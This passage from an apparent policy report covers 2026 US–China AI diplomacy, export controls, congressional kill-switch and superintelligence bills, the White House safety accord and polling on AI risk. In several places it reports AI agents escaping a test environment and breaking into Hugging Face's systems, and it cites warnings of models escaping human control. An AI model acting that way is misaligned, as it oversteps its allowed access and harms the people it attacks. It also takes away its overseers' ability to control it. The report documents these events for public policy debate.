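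The columnist in The New Indian Express applied a third model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The columnist thought Amodei had assumed this outcome and was trying to prevent it with export controls. But in the model, Subversion ends when the country behind comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, Chinese officials' beliefs about the danger matter a great deal.

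### What Chinese officials and state media said

Chinese officials and state media objected to Amodei's plan. On 13 September the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The next day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Neither denied that AI was dangerous, and Guo said that all parties should work together on it.

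*Global Times* also published an article on critics of the essay, which People's Daily carried as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Ted Cruz and Vice President Vance had made a similar charge of rent-seeking, although they feared American regulation, while Xiao objected to restrictions on China. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies had strong incentives to make AI look more dangerous than it was, but that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

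The article misleadingly shortened a quote from Amodei, reporting that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". KPBS quoted the whole phrase, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He was comparing China with other autocracies, and he thought it was behind the US.

Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, published his own warning on 13 September in the state journal *China Cyberspace*. The Los Angeles Times described it as a rare statement that AI could endanger Communist Party control. Most of what KPBS and TVN24 reported from it concerns foreign use of AI, so it may offer the American researchers less support than readers might have thought. Chen feared that "hostile forces" would use AI against China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", and that spies would use it to collect secrets.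 He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to China's computer networks. He may well conclude from this that China should build stronger models than the American ones.

A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence that some people in Beijing fear losing control of AI. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post on Trump's remarks about superintelligence, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's main readers are party officials, so the essay is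 less likely than a Foreign Ministry statement to have been meant mainly for Americans.

None of these statements committed a Chinese company to slow down. President Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that AI should remain under human control, but he has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, which would be hard to control once downloaded. Budd was therefore right about what China was doing in September, but he could not know how it would respond to a US offer of a deal, because nobody had made one.

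### What Trump and Xi agreed

Clinton wanted to make such an offer. On 11 September, with Xi due at the White House in two weeks, she urged the government to "come up with a plan to enlist the Chinese". The Center for American Progress thought the two countries should use their September talks to discuss loss of control and explicitly start considering how to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but argued that ignoring a possible opening would be more foolish than testing it.

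Trump and Xi had already discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May. According to News' *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi* (2026), Trump told reporters afterwards that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" and that the two countries were fighting for the lead, with others far behind. He did not tell them what the safeguards might be.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Analysts expected little more than symbolic agreements, and AI shared the agenda with Taiwan, tariffs and supplies of rare earths, metals needed to make missiles and electronics.

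The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported a White House statement that the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of AI. However, *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's official news agency, Xinhua, referred throughout to artificial intelligence. American and Chinese officials had already held a dialogue on AI in 2024, under President Biden.

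If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel does not slow AI development in either country, and either could stay silent about an incident that embarrassed it.

Immediately after the summit, Trump ruled out both slowing AI development and working with China, arguing that the leading country should not share what it has. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that he put the American lead at one to two years. Being ahead is a good reason to keep the designs of advanced models secret, but a weaker reason to withhold safety methods, because Americans would also suffer if a Chinese system escaped control.

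In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for the US and China to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the understanding on military decisions that followed did not address the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for the incident channel. He still wanted the US to hold "the line on export controls" while it sought cooperation on safety, and still thought pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable.

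A more ambitious agreement would need a way to check compliance. The columnist in The New Indian Express pointed out that the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Satellites cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself, and a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

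Governments could more easily limit the number of chips in a data centre, because inspectors can count them. But Amodei conceded that companies might find ways around limits on inputs. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. American companies can admit them voluntarily, but China would have to let outsiders into its most valuable laboratories, and the US would have to let evaluators whom China trusted into its own.

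### How long the American lead is

If the US cannot yet verify an agreement, how much it could slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk, reported that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave a similar figure of six to seven months. Both are well below Trump's estimate of one to two years. If Chinese labs kept their present pace, a lead of six to seven months would not cover the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted for alignment research.

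The gap can look much smaller on other measures. Hindustan Times cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This may be consistent with the estimate in months, because gaining a few points on a test can take half a year.

An article in ChinaTalk argued that an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese labs too, whatever Beijing intended, because they depend on American progress. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and use American chips. The article estimated that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages. If this is right, the premise that China will keep going at full speed is partly false.

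The writer considered two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits how much computing power companies may use or how far they may automate their research. This would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. The US also has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and would still have about eight times as much if it gave up half.

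The other way is to let companies keep developing models but make them wait longer to release them. If copying saves Chinese labs about six months, a six-month delay would deny them about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk's writer concluded that the US could regulate without waiting for an agreement. But delaying releases, which Musk had also suggested, would not slow recursive self-improvement inside the labs, and it would give spies a stronger reason to steal models before release.

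The federal government's chip policy is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge each licence application to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China separately, instead of presuming it would refuse, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In July some H200s went to Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, called the quantity "trivial". The sales may not have helped China much, because Nvidia's most advanced chips remained banned and NDTV reported that Beijing had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry.

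Illegal and indirect access may matter more. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that America must win the race, and warned that smuggling and loopholes seemed to have let large quantities of advanced American technology reach China. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres. NDTV reported that Trump's administration had held back from tougher measures against smuggling there and had declined to sanction Chinese companies that systematically distilled American models. One reason for caution is that China could retaliate by restricting rare-earth exports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the American AI boom also depends on Chinese components for data centres.

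When Trump avoided a trade war over chips, perhaps rightly, he accepted that some other interests could outweigh a few months of the American lead. He and Johnson had refused to accept this when the other interest was safety.

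## What Congress and the White House did in response

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposed bills to make frontier AI safer. President Trump had instead persuaded six companies to sign a short list of promises, and the White House had set deadlines for some of them. Most of the bills were proposed before Jacob Coxon resigned, so it is hard to tell what the researchers' warnings changed.

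### The two House bills of July

On 23 July, about a week after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, House members introduced two AI safety bills with sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the simpler one, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the bill applies to companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model. If a deployed model caused catastrophic harm, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict or shut down the model. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

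Without any such law, the Commerce Department had already issued an export control order on 12 June that temporarily took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought their safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks were too weak. Lieu argued that the episode proved his point, since officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill may also have a gap. If "deployed" means released to customers, Homeland Security could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test.

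Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the more ambitious FRONTIER Act the same day. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of the four was Scott Peters, who had urged Governor Newsom to veto California's SB 1047 in 2024. Peters may have come to take the risks more seriously, or he may prefer federal rules to state ones.

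The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the largest models to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and give outside reviewers access. A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

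The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Reuters reported in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026) that technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups criticised it, because it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. This pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of regulation therefore had to decide whether to give up existing state laws for a federal one that might be much weaker by the time Congress passed it.

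A week before Coxon resigned, Trahan pressed the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill, calling the current federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). On 17 September Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined package in December.

### When Sanders and Casar introduced their ban

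Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation, and introduced it on 23 September, fifteen days after. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 3 September as the date of introduction, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the legislation "forthcoming" that day, and on 16 September WLRN still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. The sponsors released the text on 23 September and said they were introducing it that day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that the bill did not yet have a number.

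They also narrowed the definition. The 3 September summary included systems that only match people. The later definition appears in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It covers a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one able to destroy or disempower humanity.

But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Dario Amodei had told senators in 2023 that AI tools could already supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, so the ban, read strictly, might cover products already on sale. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

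Developers of advanced AI would have to show their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before release. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", in which the government forces them to dissolve.

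Some people at the frontier labs supported the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach". In July he had urged Congress to act swiftly on the AI Kill Switch Act, in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Few Republicans were likely to endorse the ban if even a group that campaigns for AI safety would not.

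By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban that covered only recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a ban would be hard to draft because engineers at the labs already use AI to write code for the next model, and legislators would have to specify how much of this to allow.

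### The negotiations in the Senate

The Democrat Amy Klobuchar had promised a bill well before the warnings. On 30 July she said she and the Republican leader, John Thune, would advance one "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Ted Cruz also took part in the negotiations. Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold 2026) reported that people following the talks thought this was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.

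The senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as reasonable. In ordinary negligence cases, courts settle that question over many years by ruling on past accidents. Nobody could wait for such rulings if the accident might be a catastrophe, so the bill's value depended heavily on the auditors and what they were allowed to see.

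The negotiators had also not agreed on how much power the government would have to block the release of a model it thought unsafe. One version of the bill would have let companies challenge such a decision in federal court, and the same part would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. By 11 September, senators were again disagreeing over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

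Thune remained publicly hopeful, saying on 23 September that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Six days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that the senators might not introduce a bill before the election. After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

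### Kennedy's kill switch and Paul's objection

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to bypass the negotiations. On the evening of 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the model's developer would decide when to use the switch. Lieu and Moran would have given Homeland Security a say. Kennedy warned that recursive self-improvement could, in the worst case, put a model beyond effective human control.

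Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected, saying that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it and that an open-ended mandate might cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the idea because he thought another study would only add delay, and his bill did not advance.

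Paul's example about doctors is mainly a complaint about drafting. A hospital's prescription software may run on an advanced model without being one itself, and it would stop working if the developer switched that model off. Lieu and Moran had reduced the problem by covering only companies with very large revenues from powerful models, and Kennedy could have used the same threshold.

Paul's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. The next day he called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, without hearing from people who work in it (Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026)). Unanimous consent would have let the Senate pass the bill without that testimony. But senators had been holding hearings on AI since May 2023, and Kennedy had attended the first. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, because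 lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts" (The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*).

Kennedy had predicted the day before that the Senate would not pass his bill. Senators sometimes make such requests knowing they will fail, to force an opponent to object in public. But a single objection blocks the request, so the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for a kill switch. Kennedy's remark that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for AI regulation is better evidence, though it is only his impression.

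Thune blamed Democrats for the lack of a bill. He told Fox News Digital that an updated version of a bill the Commerce Committee had passed in 2024 was available, and that "the obstacle to getting it up and going and getting it filed is Democrat." RedState went further and accused Democrats of choosing not to pass a bill that had been on Thune's desk for two years. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2024 and did not pass the original bill, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Republicans have set the Senate's agenda since.

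Thune's claim could be right about September. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so he could not pass one without Democrats. Solender found that many Democrats were already saying they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority, which gave them a reason to hold out for a stronger bill. Still, both parties contributed to the disagreement over how far to go, and the senator who stopped Kennedy was a Republican.

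| Proposal | First made public | Who could halt a model or its development | Furthest step in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft on 4 June, bill on 23 July | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe were imminent | Referral to House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The company, or Homeland Security in an emergency | Introduction in the House |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | 30 July | The government, subject to challenge in court | Private negotiation |
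| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | A new federal department | Introduction on 23 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Mid-September | Only the company | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |

### How bills with support in both parties stopped

The most obvious problem in the House was time. Members returned on 14 September with four working days before the election and left after three. To use the attention Coxon had attracted, a sponsor would have needed a hearing, a committee vote and a floor vote in less than a week.

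Speaker Mike Johnson decided how the House would use those few days. Solender reported that Johnson planned to bring up a bill on data centres that week, so the shortage of time was partly a matter of priorities. House members can bypass a Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. But a bill must first have spent 30 working days of the House in committee, and the July bills had far fewer than that before the election.

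The division of work among committees also slowed the bills. If Obernolte and Trahan had filed their June draft as one bill, it might have gone to eight committees, because it also covered research funding, school curricula and teacher training. They split it up, and the House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, with a second referral to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Splitting the draft let the less controversial parts advance, but it separated the safety rules from popular measures that might have helped them pass.

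Even a bill that passed Congress would have gone to President Trump, who said existing law already gave the government adequate tools. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. A Republican who voted for AI rules in September would have annoyed him just before an election, and the rules would probably not have become law.

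The bills that Congress has not passed, including the testing bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, although Democrats will then control the committees and the floor.

### The White House accord

With no bill close to passing, the administration turned to the companies. On 15 September Johnson told reporters that Congress and the White House were summoning the heads of the frontier labs and that he expected a meeting within about a week. Trump met them on 29 September, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI. The accord covers the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, and does not deal separately with machines that exceed human ability.

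Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company while Sam Altman was speaking at its developer conference. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

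The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The lowest is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unintentionally. Above that, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor then assesses the controls too. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

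The accord's measures resemble the way large companies manage their finances, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and accountants have detailed standards to apply. Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duty. The accord says only that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

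Trump compared the accord to a constitution, called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This was consistent with his earlier advice that worried companies should restrain themselves. It fits less well with his charge that they wanted to form a cartel, since under the accord the industry's leaders meet regularly to set common rules. However, agreeing on how to test a model harms competition less than agreeing to delay one.

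Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did give Amodei the outside checks he had asked for, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

Casar had criticised voluntary commitments six days earlier, telling reporters that letting companies decide how much risk to take "is not how this works in any other industry". Blumenthal had made a similar complaint in 2023 about the promises seven companies gave President Biden. The new accord is more specific than a general promise to be careful, since anyone can ask whether a company has appointed an auditor. Outsiders will find it harder to learn whether the auditor discovered anything serious, because the reports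 go to the company's own board.

Basu wrote that, according to a *New York Times* report published on the day of the signing, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a company would already have had people raising concerns, which is roughly what the second layer is meant to provide. The accord would have helped only if an outside auditor or an independent director had insisted on action and the executives had complied.

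On 3 December the White House set deadlines. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. (The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.) Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before there are standards to judge the controls against. This order may be sensible, since finding auditors takes time, but it means nobody will know before February how demanding the accord is.

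### A new name and an investigation

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he would replace the term "artificial intelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". He then ordered federal agencies, on the day of the accord, to say "Super Intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the term into law. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not change the legal definition of AI.

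The bills contain their own definitions, so the order has little direct effect on them, but it may make the debate more confusing. In the same UN speech, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar replied the next day that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Trump seems to have meant AI in general, while Casar meant the machines his bill would ban.

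The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, went further than the accord by using compulsory powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

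The subpoena to OpenAI makes it less likely that the investigation is retaliation against Anthropic, which Trump's officials had been fighting since February, though it does not rule that out. The investigation also tests Trump's claim that existing law is enough. The commission is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suits cases where a company misleads customers about its safeguards but is poorly suited to a dangerous model that a company has described honestly or never released. That power could still give the accord some force, because a company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and did not might be accused of deceiving its customers.

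### What can be traced to the warnings

Most of the measures existed before 8 September, which is the clearest test of whether they were a response. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate negotiations all date from July or earlier. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, and the administration had a voluntary review of new models in place by early August, The Straits Times reported. Sanders and Casar announced their ban before Coxon resigned, and justified it by citing AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, above all the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

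These incidents probably influenced Congress more than any researcher did. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act the day after Coxon's post, but even that bill cited the Hugging Face attack. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would work out how to track and control AI agents. The attack can't explain all of Congress's response, because Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, before it happened.

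The warnings are more likely to have influenced Kennedy's request. He made it eight days after Coxon's post, and he talked about the researchers' concern that machines would escape human control. The warnings probably also contributed to the accord. Johnson announced the meeting with the companies while answering questions about whether AI would kill everyone, three days after Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed a slowdown. Without that pressure, a president who had just called the danger a hoax would have had little reason to invite the companies to sign anything about safety. But the summer's incidents probably contributed too, since the accord mentions models that break into other systems.

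The warnings brought the Senate bill more attention but helped it less than its supporters expected, and the talks still stalled within three weeks. The warnings may even have made agreement harder by encouraging Democrats to hope for more than Thune and Cruz would accept. Nobody outside the negotiations can be sure, and the senators had already disagreed about how far to go. The renaming order is the hardest response to link to the warnings. Trump announced it eight days after his hoax posts, when he was trying to make people more optimistic about AI, but he said he was changing the name because the old one sounded fake.

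## What Republican and Democratic voters believe

Most voters in both parties wanted the government to regulate AI more strictly, which Congress had failed to do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans held this view, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Democrats and Republicans differed less over whether AI might destroy humanity than over how serious its risks were in general or whether the government was doing enough about them.

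### How the gap changes with the question

Politico's September poll let people choose among several levels of risk from AI. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, days after the Anthropic researchers' warnings, and grouped them by their 2024 vote. The Blaze reported that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, and 27% of Trump voters and 29% of Harris voters saw a moderate one.

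The gap between Trump and Harris voters widens as lower levels of concern are included. Equal shares of each group were in the most alarmed category, but 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters saw at least a significant risk, a gap of 9 points. Including those who saw a moderate risk raises the shares to 61% and 72%, a gap of 11 points.

The two groups were a little further apart on policy, with 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanting to pause AI development. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted it to continue. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish newspaper report, people who chose the pause were also agreeing that AI was already good enough. That might appeal to someone who is tired of new products but doesn't fear extinction.

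Other pollsters found larger gaps. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, published in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In an AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quoted a Republican in Albuquerque who worried that AI would make people lazy but said its speed "doesn't really bother me".

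Neither question mentioned extinction, so a Democrat who calls AI's risks very serious may be thinking of something else. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about particular risks one at a time from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. The gap was almost twice as wide on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. Democrats in the AP-NORC poll also cared more about limiting environmental harm than Republicans did. Older disagreements about inequality and the environment probably account for part of the gap on AI's risks in general.

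| Statement | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, 13–15 September | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will | Politico, 13–15 September | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI development should pause | Politico, 13–15 September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
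| Government regulation should be stricter | Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Politico's figures are for Harris and Trump voters, so they leave out people who did not vote in 2024. Nonvoters seem to have been less sure about a pause, since 22% of the whole sample did not know, compared with 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters.

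### Why estimates of the fear of extinction differ so much

Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans say they fear extinction by AI, depending on what pollsters ask. In June 2026, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In October, 33% of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction, while 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

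These poll results are compatible. A voter might put the chance of extinction within a decade at 15%, agreeing with Evan Hubinger that it is more than 10%. That voter thinks AI could threaten humankind and is probably concerned about it, so would count towards the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac totals. But if they think the risk stays well below 50% after that, they would not call extinction likely and would be among the unconvinced in The Argument's poll.

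Even two questions about likelihood can give very different results. Android Central reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll from autumn 2025 in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, nearly twice The Argument's figure. The Yahoo/YouGov poll also asked about several other predictions, including that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, which 63% thought likely. Agreeing with one alarming prediction may make people more likely to agree with the next. The Argument also polled only registered voters. Because of these differences, the gap between the two figures doesn't show that fear of extinction halved between the polls.

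When asked to choose, 52% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own. Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony about biological weapons may therefore be closer to what many voters fear than Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence.

### Opinion before the September warnings

Voters in both parties feared AI long before Coxon resigned. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 people on 18–21 July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. It is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen, which may explain why so many people in both parties did.

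Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found almost no difference between the parties, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans seeing AI as very or extremely risky for society. The report was published in the summer of 2026, but its survey of 2,519 adults took place in October 2025, so it does not measure opinion just before the warnings. Views differed more by age than by party, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 seeing the risk as that high, compared with 44.1% of those over 65.

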